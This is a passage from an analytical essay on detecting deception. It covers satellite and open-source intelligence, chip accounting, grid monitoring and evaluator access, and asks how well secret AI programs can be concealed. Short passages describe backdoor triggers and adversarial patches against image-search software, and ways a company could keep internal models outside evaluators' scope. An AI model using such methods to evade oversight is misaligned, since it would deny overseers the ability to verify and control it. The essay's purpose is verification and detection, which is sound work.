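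Bruce gives several reasons why the work did not last. It belonged partly to collection, partly to analysis and partly to counterintelligence, so managers kept moving it and were never comfortable with where they had put it. Once managers accepted that every analyst should think about deception, they saw less need for specialists. Major deceptions are also rarely discovered, while terrorism and war need attention every day. And when the specialists did find a deception, as at Rabta, they exposed a colleague's mistake.

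Bruce held several of the posts in this history and wants the specialty restored, so his evidence deserves scrutiny. The article records staff, courses and awards in some detail, but does not measure whether the agencies caught a larger share of deceptions when they had specialists. Bruce also cites his own study of eight intelligence failures, in which denial contributed to all eight and deception to six. Without a similar count for intelligence successes, these figures do not show how much difference denial or deception made.

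One of the eight failures was the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, in which analysts gave too much weight to concealment. A larger counter-deception staff could have made that mistake worse. McPherson argues that a specialist team might have recognized Saddam Hussein's bluff and perhaps prevented the war. That is possible, but only if the team had considered whether Iraq was pretending to have weapons as seriously as whether it was hiding them.

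In 2020 Bruce urged the agencies to restore a strong central committee, and suggested placing specialists in their own units, in small support teams or among ordinary analysts. In 2023 Regens and Vandepeer described a difficulty that would remain under any of these arrangements. Governments rely on their intelligence services to detect deception, but deception also reaches them through those services. Intelligence staff search for signs of the enemy's plans, so they are likely to pick up the signs that a deceiver has prepared for them.

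### Do the methods work?

The evidence for these methods is thin. The Chekhov, Sharapovo and Rabta cases show that analysts can detect even elaborate deceptions, but nobody knows how often the same methods failed. The experiments Heuer cites are better evidence of the problem than of any solution. In one, people kept their estimates too close to a starting figure even after researchers had shown them the bias and urged them to resist it. Heuer repeated several of the experiments with intelligence analysts and got similar results, but only in informal classroom demonstrations.

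Research on lying offers limited help. *The gap between reality and research*, a review of studies from police work, disputes an earlier review and concludes that people can detect lies significantly more often than they would by chance. However, a detective can question a suspect and check the answers, whereas Belland's analysts mostly see photographs and messages and never meet the Arvian officers who may have staged them.

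A fair test of a course, checklist or computer program for detecting deception has to include honest cases as well as deceptive ones. Suppose training raises the share of deceptions that analysts catch from 40% to 60%, but also raises the share of honest files they call deceptive from 10% to 30%. In 1,000 files, of which 100 are deceptive, the trained analysts would catch 20 more deceptions and wrongly flag 180 more honest files. An experiment that used only deceptive files would make the training look successful because it would not measure these false alarms.

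Researchers would need about 95 trained and 95 untrained analysts, each judging one deceptive file, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 40% to 60% in correct judgments. An intelligence agency could reduce that number by giving each analyst several files. It would have to use obscure or invented cases, because any analyst who has taken a course on deception would recognize a famous one such as Normandy.

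## Commercial satellites and open sources

R. V. Jones's advice to open as many channels as possible was once practical only for governments. The United States began licensing private imaging satellites in 1992, and a newspaper, a university or a rival state can now buy much of the imagery that only spy satellites used to collect. In open-source intelligence, researchers combine these images with material that people publish anyway, such as ship positions, government tenders and phone videos.

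### What outsiders can buy or find

A satellite image's resolution is roughly the size of the smallest detail it shows, and the revisit time is the time between images of the same place. Companies usually trade one for the other. Planet Labs, a Californian company, has about 200 satellites that photograph much of the Earth every day, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. Most of its images have a resolution of about 3 meters, so a truck 9 meters long is three pixels long. Vantor, formerly called Maxar, has only ten satellites, but their images can show an object the size of a cutting board. The same truck is about 30 pixels long in those images.

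| Source | Typical detail and timing | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical images | 30 cm, up to 15 times a day at priority sites; 3 m, about once a day for most land | Shapes, colors, progress of construction | Cloud and darkness |
| Radar images | About 25 cm from the best commercial satellites; free images at about 20 m every week or so | Works at night and through cloud | Hard to interpret |
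| Thermal images | 100 m, free, about every eight days; a few meters from some commercial sensors | Whether a plant or an engine is running | Usually too coarse for single vehicles |
| Radio mapping | About hourly for most places | Ships and radars that are transmitting | Misses anything silent |
| Ship and aircraft broadcasts | Every few seconds | Identity and route | Crews can switch them off or falsify them |
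| Procurement records | Irregular | What a building is for and who supplies it | Governments can stop publishing them |
| Social media | Within minutes | Views from the ground, including of people | Easy to stage or copy |

Frequent satellite passes matter most for detecting short activities. If Arvia needs three hours of daylight to load its landing craft, a satellite that passes once a day at a random time has a one in eight chance of catching it. Fifteen evenly spaced passes a day would leave gaps of 96 minutes, much shorter than the gaps India could use in 1998. But a cloudy day would block the view on every optical pass.

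One source can correct another. For example, a captain can switch off a ship's tracking signal or make it report a false position, but the ship's radar still transmits. HawkEye 360, a company with 30 satellites, can locate the ship from those transmissions, and a photograph may then identify it.

Public documents can reveal a site's purpose, which images rarely do. In 2018 researchers found detention camps in the Chinese region of Xinjiang partly by matching construction tenders, which described walls and watchtowers, with satellite images of the sites.

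### China's missile silos

In early 2021 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists described about 16 new missile silos at Jilantai, a training area in northern China. The builders had covered some of the holes with large domed shelters. Decker Eveleth, a researcher working with Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute, reasoned that new silos elsewhere might have the same shelters, and searched for such shelters in Planet's satellite images of China's northern deserts.

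Eveleth found about 120 construction sites near Yumen, in Gansu province, spaced roughly 3 km apart in a grid. Many of them were under the same kind of dome. Sharper images showed trenches that probably carried cables to underground control centers. The Washington Post reported the discovery on 30 June 2021.

Some Chinese commentators said that the sites were a wind farm, a reasonable first guess because Gansu has many. Eveleth inferred that the holes were for silos from the domed shelters that hid them. Suppose an analyst had put the odds at 10 to 1 in favor of wind turbines, but thought the domes were 200 times as likely at a silo field as at a wind farm. The odds would then be 20 to 1 in favor of silos, a probability of about 95%.

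Four weeks later Kristensen and Matt Korda reported a second field near Hami, about 380 km to the northwest, with the same domes and spacing. In August Roderick Lee, who worked for a US Air Force research institute, identified a third near Ordos. These finds were good evidence for the original interpretation, because a mistake about one site would have been unlikely to lead researchers to two more. In November the Pentagon's annual report on China's military said that China was building three fields with hundreds of silos. The Pentagon has its own satellites, so this was a partly independent check, although the American military also had an interest in stressing the threat. US Strategic Command said the public was discovering what the command had been saying all along.

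The images could not show how many silos would hold missiles. Lewis suggested that China might move a small number of missiles among many silos, so that an attacker would have to aim at every silo. In December 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had loaded more than 100 of the roughly 320 silos. An analyst who had assumed one missile per silo could have overestimated the number of missiles by a factor of three.

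The case is also a weak test of whether outsiders can find something a government is determined to hide, because China built the silos in open desert and may not have minded who saw them. Even so, work at Yumen had gone on for more than a year before anyone outside government noticed. Planet had been photographing the area throughout, but nobody had known what to look for.

### What satellites miss

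Satellite images show only the roof of a laboratory. Analysts can use them to measure an AI data center from outside, for example, but not to learn what the chips are computing. Underground work is even harder to observe, although digging leaves heaps of earth and the finished site needs air and power.

Intentions are even harder to determine from imagery. In the winter of 2021–22, anyone could buy or download pictures of Russian troops gathering near Ukraine. American and British officials predicted an invasion, but French military intelligence thought it would harm Russia too much for Russia to attempt it. All three countries had good evidence about the troops but disagreed about what Russia would do with them.

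### Fake objects and fake pictures

Russia and Ukraine have both used inflatable and wooden decoys, and Russia has painted silhouettes of bombers on its runways. A painted bomber may pass for a real one in optical satellite images but should not in radar images, because it has no height and little metal. An inflatable tank with a heater and a metal coating is more convincing but also more expensive.

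Faking a satellite image of an object now costs less than faking the object itself. In July 2026 Google paused its AI-generated satellite images after journalists, human rights advocates and analysts objected (Brumfiel, 2026, *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*). One analyst called the opportunities for abuse "literally boundless." One AI-generated picture showed several fires on and near Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal.

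Forging a satellite image may not be enough to deceive analysts, because they can check it against other images. Anyone who doubts a picture of a burning oil terminal can look for the same fire in images from another company or from Copernicus, the European Union's free satellite program. To defeat this check, a forger would have to corrupt all these archives or choose a place and time that no other satellite covered. But the check takes time, and the forger may need the picture to be believed for only a few hours.

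A deceiver can also attack the software that searches images. Nobody can look at every picture Planet takes, so analysts use programs to pick out the interesting ones. *The emerging AI battlespace* (Jingjie He, 2026) cites experiments in which patterned patches on or near vehicles made a program less likely to recognize them from above. Other researchers have planted hidden triggers in a program's training data, so that the program works normally until a particular pattern appears.

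A person would probably notice an odd pattern on the roof of a truck, but only if the program selected the image for inspection. Analysts can reduce the danger by using several programs with different training and checking a random sample of the images the programs reject. The published experiments do not show how often such attacks would work against an agency's own software, which the attacker may never have seen.

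### Who can switch the pictures off

American satellite licenses let the government order a company to withhold images for national security reasons, a power known as shutter control. By May 2026 the government had never formally used this power, according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), but had restricted access to images in other ways. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. In 2025 the government temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images that the United States had paid for.

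The largest restrictions so far followed the American and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. Images from Planet helped journalists show that a missile strike on a school in Minab, which killed about 175 people, was probably American. On 6 March Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf by four days. Within a week it lengthened the delay to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran. The company said it wanted to keep adversaries from using the images to attack allied forces and civilians, and that the delay was "not the result of a directive or requirement from any government" (The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*).

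On 4 April Planet told customers that the US government had asked all providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery." It then stopped releasing images taken since about 9 March, except case by case. Vantor also limited access but told CJR that it had received no explicit request and was following its own long-standing policies. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the government approached Vantor less formally. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) points out that the government is these companies' largest customer and can influence them without a legal order.

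Planet reopened much of its archive in early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). On 6 October Apollo Mapping, which resells images, wrote in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the zones where it could not deliver had reached parts of Europe and North America but had shrunk significantly in recent weeks. In late November Militarnyi still described Planet's access to the Middle East as only partly restored. The House Intelligence Committee had meanwhile asked for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work for the government.

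Researchers disagreed about the motive. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the Middlebury Institute, told CJR that a two-week delay was enough to stop an enemy from using the images for targeting, and guessed that the longer delay was meant to prevent embarrassment. Officials and members of Congress suspected that Iran had used commercial images to choose targets, but in May CJR found no evidence that the images came from an American company. Iran had its own satellite images and reportedly received others from China. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other sellers quickly offered pictures of places American companies had stopped showing.

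The effect on warning depends on what the watcher is looking for. A 14-day delay hardly matters in a search for silos that take more than a year to build. The same delay would make images useless for warning of an attack like Egypt's in 1973, which came five days after the exercise used as cover began. An indefinite block also affects the monitoring of slow projects. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) lists the monitoring of Iran's nuclear program among the work that the block hinders.

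The Washington Post worked around the block by using images from Iran, which had released pictures of more than a hundred successful strikes on sites used by the United States and its partners. Iran had reason to exaggerate, so reporters compared its pictures with older ones from Planet and blurrier ones from Copernicus. The Iranian images appeared to be genuine. The reporters counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment that Iran had damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. Ten of the structures were not in Iran's pictures, so the reporters needed other sources to find damage Iran had left out as well as to detect forgeries.

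### Attention on Kherson, attack at Kharkiv

In the summer of 2022 Ukrainian officials spoke openly about retaking Kherson, in the south. Russia sent some of its better units there, some of them from the Kharkiv region in the northeast. Ukraine attacked near Kherson on 29 August. About a week later it broke through the weakened Russian lines near Kharkiv and retook thousands of square kilometers within days.

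Ukraine's deception used a real offensive. Ukraine attacked Kherson first and recovered the city in November, but its emphasis on Kherson made Kharkiv seem unimportant. Ukrainian forces near Kharkiv were not completely hidden, and some Russian military bloggers had written about a build-up there.

*Assessing Deception Projection via OSINT* (Mitchell, 2024) counts how often English and Russian online sources mentioned a Kherson counteroffensive between April and August 2022. The mentions increased along with Russian troop movements. Mitchell suggests that repetition made the story more convincing, and warns that officers' personal phones can carry such stories into a headquarters without intelligence staff checking them. But Mitchell says the data cannot firmly establish cause and effect. Russian reinforcements would have produced more news about Kherson even if no Russian commander had believed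 what he read online.

It is also unclear how much of the talk began as deception. A Ukrainian special forces spokesman afterward described the southern offensive as a large disinformation operation. But that September, The New York Times reported that Ukraine had first wanted one big attack in the south and divided it in two after war games with American officers. Ukraine may have started with a sincere plan and taken advantage of the publicity around it once Russia had reacted.

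### Harder to deceive, or only different

People who sell satellite data tend to think it has made hiding much harder. In March 2026 a Vantor executive, Susanne Hake, wrote that when images are widely available "it becomes much harder to obscure what is actually happening." Within days Vantor stopped its occasional public releases of images from the Gulf.

New America takes a more mixed view in a 2025 study, which notes that nearly any armed force can now buy the means to detect deception, but that the same networks let a deceiver insert false data. Before Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, it encouraged both Russia and its own allies to believe that it could no longer mount a large offensive. The study collects examples rather than counting failures, so it cannot show whether deception now works more or less often than it used to.

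The Chinese silos support the first view, and Kharkiv and Kursk support the second. Large construction projects have become very hard to hide from anyone who searches in the right place. Armies have also become harder to hide, but an accurate count of them may not show where or whether they will attack. Suppose Belland can photograph every landing craft Arvia owns, and Arvia moors half of them opposite each island. The photographs are equally likely whichever island is the target, so they leave the odds at 1 to 1. A planted rumor with a likelihood ratio of 4 would then make Belland 80% sure that the target is West.

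Open sources can help a deceiver as well, by providing feedback that once required a spy. Arvia can buy pictures of its own port and correct whatever looks wrong. It can also read the work of outside analysts, who usually explain their reasoning so that others can check it. Eveleth and Lewis reported that domed shelters had revealed the Yumen silos, so the next government to build a silo field knows to use a different cover.

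## What secret AI programs can and cannot hide

A large AI data center is about as hard to hide as a field of missile silos. The biggest ones use as much power as a mid-sized city and take a year or two to build. But unlike a silo, which has one use, a data center can be used to train a secret model one week and to answer customers' questions the next, with no change that a satellite could photograph. Other parts of an AI program leave much smaller traces.

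| Part of the program | What outsiders can observe | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales, company accounts, customs records | Where each chip is and who uses it |
| Buildings and cooling | Size, progress of construction, fans, generators | Which chips are inside and what they compute |
| Power | Substations and permits; the load itself, with access to meters | What the power is for |
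| Staff | Job moves, publications | Current work |
| Research ideas | Published papers | Unpublished results |
| Trained models | Released products | Unreleased models and their use inside the developer |

### Buildings and cooling

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, keeps a public catalogue of AI data centers and measures their capacity in equivalents of one Nvidia H100 chip. When the catalogue opened in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 3 December 2026 the share had risen to an estimated 46%, although Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

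Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling units on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Researchers can then estimate the site's power from the number and size of its fans, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of about 210 megawatts (MW), almost exactly what a permit document implied. Most estimates are rougher, and about 80% of them should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. When the researchers mistook one type of cooler for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

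Converting power into computing capacity also requires knowing which chips a site uses. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, has 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW, or about 1,180 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 on 170 MW at a site in Inner Mongolia, or about 480 per megawatt. An analyst who knew only the Chinese site's power and assumed it used American chips would overestimate its capacity by a factor of about two and a half.

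Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use because the number and type of chips are hard to work out from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that satellites cannot see chips. But it found discrepancies between companies' announcements and satellite images of sites in Tennessee and the United Arab Emirates, so the images were a useful check on the companies.

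Satellites become much less useful as sites get smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably reveal sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that size, the cooling equipment looks increasingly like that of an ordinary commercial building. The evidence comes from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, whose image-recognition program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed four smaller ones. If the sample had included 30 large sites, finding all of them would still be consistent with a program that misses almost one in ten. None of the sites was deliberately hidden. Cooling is also not always visible, even at large sites. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon building can house tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious fans outside.

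A site's absence from the catalogue is therefore weak evidence that it does not exist. Suppose Belland thinks there is a 20% chance that Arvia has a secret site with 50,000 H100-equivalents, and finds no such site in a catalogue like Epoch AI's. If Belland used the 46% coverage as its chance of finding the site, it would lower its estimate to 12%. But Epoch AI learns of most sites from news, company announcements and existing databases, which are unlikely to mention a secret one. If the real chance of finding it was 10%, the estimate should fall only to 18%.

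### Counting chips

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so outsiders can estimate the total and subtract the chips whose owners they know. UN inspectors did much the same with Iraq's growth medium. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. (The unit is probably H100-equivalents, since ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts Epoch AI's total at 20 million of those.) Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners as a group and 3.4 million to smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

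Epoch AI estimated who owns the chips without tracking individual ones. According to the *Methodology* for its ownership estimates, researchers start from Nvidia's revenue and divide it among customers using analysts' estimates, press reports and the customers' own spending. For example, they raised Meta's share for 2025 from about 11% to 13%, partly because Meta's total spending had grown so fast. In a total of 20 million H100-equivalents, an error of 1% would be 200,000. The count could therefore expose a hidden program with several million chips, but not one with 100,000, which is smaller than that error.

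The ownership figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also do not show who uses the chips or which country they are in, the two things a watcher most wants to know.

### What smuggling does to the count

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the AI computing capacity in China. Most of these chips were probably recorded as sales to companies in other countries, so the sales figures still give the right world total but misstate who has the chips.

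The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling becomes public. Court cases and press reports describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. If that is 80% of the real total, the total is about 375,000, and if it is 10%, the total is about 3 million, before any reduction for doubtful cases. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also estimated the total from the number of dealers in China and how much each one sells. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, but they used some of the same cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

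Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents computing to Chinese customers, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but an audit by Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but it did not say how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The 50,000 chips missing from the audit account for about 40% of the capacity in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, which would shrink to about 170,000 H100-equivalents without them. Epoch AI had allowed for the possibility that none of these chips reached China.

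Two other checks resemble the ones that exposed Iraq's plant at Al Hakam. A company in Bangkok reportedly received servers worth about $2.5 billion. They would have needed over 100 MW of power, and Thailand's data centers have only a few hundred MW in total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares customs records for 2024 and 2025, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large fits the other evidence of smuggling.

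Smuggling shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can move without appearing correctly in anyone's records. It does not imply a secret AI program, because the known dealers sold to many customers, often a few hundred chips at a time, and most buyers probably wanted them for ordinary business.

### Watching the power grid

Electricity meters can reveal sites far too small for satellites to identify. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, asked whether the United States could find clusters of only 16 H100 chips on its own grid, in case someone split a secret training run among many of them. With cooling, each cluster would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Few businesses use power so steadily (only six in a sample of 796 larger buildings did), so a cluster with its own meter would be easy to notice.

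Utilities have found hidden loads of this size. Cannabis growers in British Columbia were once stealing power at about 4,000 sites, each using roughly as much as a 16-chip cluster. The utility compared the power entering parts of its grid with the amount customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

Monitoring works less well when a cluster shares a meter with a much larger user. Inspectors would then have to visit possible sites. In Parshall's calculation, a training run uses 131 clusters, and about 235,000 American sites could each hold one. A random visit would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding a cluster, and after 5,300 visits the chance of having missed every cluster would be about 5%. Over two years, that is about 2,650 visits a year, while American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000.

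| Total calculations in the secret run | Clusters | Inspections a year | Inspections a year if more sites could hold a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,100 | 40,000 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,650 | 6,700 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because inspectors need to find only one of many clusters. The figures apply only if inspectors recognize every cluster they visit. If they recognized only half, they would need about twice as many visits. Parshall also assumes that the meter readings have not been falsified and leaves out off-grid power. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, which also run around the clock, so a steady load does not prove that a site is doing AI work.

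### Researchers, ideas and finished models

Secret AI research would leave fewer traces than past weapons programs did. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that this is because chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips. The Soviet nuclear project needed more than 600,000 people, whereas Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands, and perhaps only thousands, are relevant to advancing the most capable AI.

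Some AI research needs very little computing power. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with less than 8 H100-equivalents, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group that wanted to build a leading model would eventually have to test its ideas on bigger clusters, which are easier to detect. The comparison with weapons programs is therefore much stronger for research alone than for a whole program that ends in a large training run.

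Watchers can track a small pool of specialists. If several dozen well-known researchers left their jobs and stopped publishing, their absence would be the kind of gap Flerov noticed in 1942. This sign will become less useful as AI systems do more of the research, because using copies of a program involves no job changes for a watcher to notice. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect.

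A finished model is easier to conceal than anything used to make it. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about a terabyte at one byte each, which fits on a portable drive. Running the model for many users takes chips and power, but a data center doing so looks the same from outside as one doing other work. Parshall cites a study by Kimpson and colleagues, which found that the pattern of a facility's power use over time can show whether it is training a model or running one. An inspector with access to the meter could use this to check a company's claims about a site, but could not tell which model was running.

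### What a state can hide

Satellites are the main physical method for monitoring an uncooperative state, because aircraft need permission to enter its airspace and only its own utilities can supply meter readings. Parshall's method would therefore help a government police private groups in its own country, but would be little help in watching a rival that controlled the meters.

Outsiders can still learn a good deal about sites that a state does not try to hide. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site, which Huawei had not hidden, from satellite images, company statements and information about available chips. But Epoch AI notes that countries differ greatly in how they publish building permits, one of its best sources on future plans.

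Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. They say the range is very uncertain, and they did not study concealment in depth. Intelligence agencies may also have unpublished detection methods. Parshall, too, describes sites above 10 MW as readily detectable from space, but Parshall's source is Koopmanschap and Barten, who relied on Clymer, so the three works amount to one piece of evidence.

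A search of a country's territory would also miss the computing that its companies rent abroad. American rules generally allow Chinese companies to use restricted chips remotely in places such as Malaysia. Grunewald estimates that remote access and smuggled chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing capacity. Renting has a drawback for a secret program, however, because the foreign owner knows who the customer is and could cut off access.

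### What a company can hide

Companies in democracies find it harder than states to hide buildings, but easier to hide what happens inside them. An American data center with diesel generators normally needs an air quality permit, and local governments often post these permits online. But developers commonly ask local officials and contractors to sign confidentiality agreements, which can keep the future user's name, a clue to the building's purpose, out of public discussion for months.

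Renting chips makes their user harder to identify. OpenAI and Anthropic do not own most of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership, and the agreement for a particular data center is often secret. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* estimates how much computing each leading developer uses in total, but even an exact total would not show how a developer divided it between serving customers and training an unannounced model.

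Outsiders know least about models that companies use internally but have not released. A company can train such a model on the same chips it uses for its commercial products, then use it for months, including to help build the next one. Satellites and chip counts cannot reveal this, so outsiders depend on laws, insiders, and evaluators whom the company lets in.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but exempts these summaries from the state's public records law. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission when training a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 calculations. That duty mainly concerns models offered on the European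 market, so a purely internal model may fall outside it. Both laws rely on companies to report accurately about themselves.

Insiders can contradict an inaccurate report. California's law protects certain employees who disclose serious dangers, but it does not pay them. Scher suggests copying a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that gives people who expose financial violations 10–30% of the penalties collected. The program has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Such rewards might matter a great deal to AI researchers, who could lose valuable company shares by speaking out, but would also attract some false reports.

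In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

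These evaluators may be able to see internal models and how staff use them, which no outside sensor can show. Readers of their reports will know less, because they cannot tell whether a redaction covers a trade secret or an alarming finding. But the evaluators know what the company removed, and Anthropic has no veto, so it cannot suppress a whole report. Delays would matter most for findings about a model already in use.

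Scher compares resident auditors with the government inspectors who have worked full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The inspectors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and negotiated the terms. A company that wanted to mislead its evaluators could try to keep important work outside the agreed scope, much as officials at Obolensk used quarantine rules to keep visitors out of certain laboratories. There is no evidence that either company has done this, and a company with much to hide would be less likely to invite evaluators.

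### Which historical lessons carry over

Secret AI work is more like Biopreparat than the Indian test site at Pokhran. Fans, generators and substations show only that a data center exists. Observers therefore need indicators of its purpose, such as an unexplained customer, purchases that do not fit the declared business, or an insider's account.

In principle, the material balance used in Iraq also works well for AI chips, because they come from even fewer suppliers than growth medium did. In practice it is less precise, because a cloud company can plausibly want almost any number of chips, while Iraq ordered far more growth medium than its hospitals could have needed.

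Other lessons apply poorly to AI. Radioactive debris revealed the first Soviet bomb test, but a trained model emits nothing, and its owner never has to test it in the open. A secret AI program could therefore succeed unnoticed unless its owner used the model in public.

Building a data center takes much longer than India's preparations at Pokhran did, which gives analysts more time to notice it. But converting an existing data center from commercial to secret work may take only a change of software. Analysts could therefore have years of warning that a country was gaining the capacity for a large program, but no warning that it had started one.

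A finished data center may also hold few chips, just as most of China's new silos apparently held no missiles. An analyst who estimates computing capacity from buildings alone could overestimate it, as American analysts overestimated the Soviet missile force during the missile gap.

### Could a large program stay hidden?

People who disagree about whether a state can hide an AI data center often have sites of different sizes in mind. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and nobody seriously argues that a state could keep a building like that out of satellite images. A site with 100,000, the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range, would have 9% of that capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months. If that trend continued, the hidden site would have about 2% of the largest site's capacity after fourteen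 months.

This makes a hidden program look less and less competitive, but such a program may not need to keep up. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100 chips could finish a training run of 10^27 calculations in two years, so 100,000 could do it in about five months. A run of that size is a hundred times the level at which European law requires notification. Better methods also reduce, each year, the computing power needed for a given ability. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect detection to become harder over time, and think it will fail before other ways of enforcing an AI agreement, such as tracking new chips from the factory.

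Parshall is more optimistic, at least about private groups, because a secret program depends on people. Even a program scattered over many small sites would need technicians to repair the machines, and electricians and other workers might notice unusual equipment. If 1,000 people know about a program and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of exposing it convincingly, the chance of exposure is 63% in the first year and more than 99% within five years.

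That argument depends on the leak rate, which can be far lower in a police state. Biopreparat had at least 50,000 employees and operated for about fifteen years before Pasechnik's account persuaded Western leaders. If it was that large throughout, it had one convincing defector per 750,000 person-years. At that rate, a program known to 1,000 people would have less than a 1% chance of exposure in five years. Biopreparat is an extreme case, and Western agencies had other evidence before Pasechnik arrived, but it shows that a large staff does not guarantee a leak. AI companies in democracies probably have much higher leak rates, because their employees can resign, travel and join a competitor.

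A company that tried to build a large secret site in a democracy would probably be discovered, because permits, utilities and former employees would all be sources of evidence. A determined state with tens of thousands of chips would more likely succeed in hiding its program. If the state had large commercial data centers, it might not need a hidden site, since it could run the secret program in those known facilities.

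## AI developers' announcements and silences as evidence

Satellites and chip counts cannot show what an AI developer does with its chips, so outsiders rely mostly on the developer's own statements. These are weak indicators because a developer often has reason to make them whether or not they are true.

Those reasons vary with the audience. A developer gains from appearing to lead its rivals when it wants money, staff or influence over policy. It gains from appearing harmless when it faces regulation, and from appearing to lag when it does not want rivals to speed up. In September 2026 an unconfirmed rumor spread that Google was close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better successors, while Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development. 凤凰网's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026) reported that some critics suspected the two companies of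 wanting rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. That is possible, but companies that sincerely feared the technology would have made the same appeal.

A statement can also leave a false impression without being a lie.

| Source of the false impression | What the developer does | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | States something it knows is untrue | Internal documents or insiders |
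| Selective truth | States true facts and leaves out others that would change the conclusion | The full set of results |
| Honest error | States something untrue that it believes | A correction once someone points out the mistake |
| Marketing | Uses words too vague to be false, such as "most powerful" | Asking for a number |

Outsiders rarely have the evidence to prove a lie, and none of the cases below requires one.

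### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its progress

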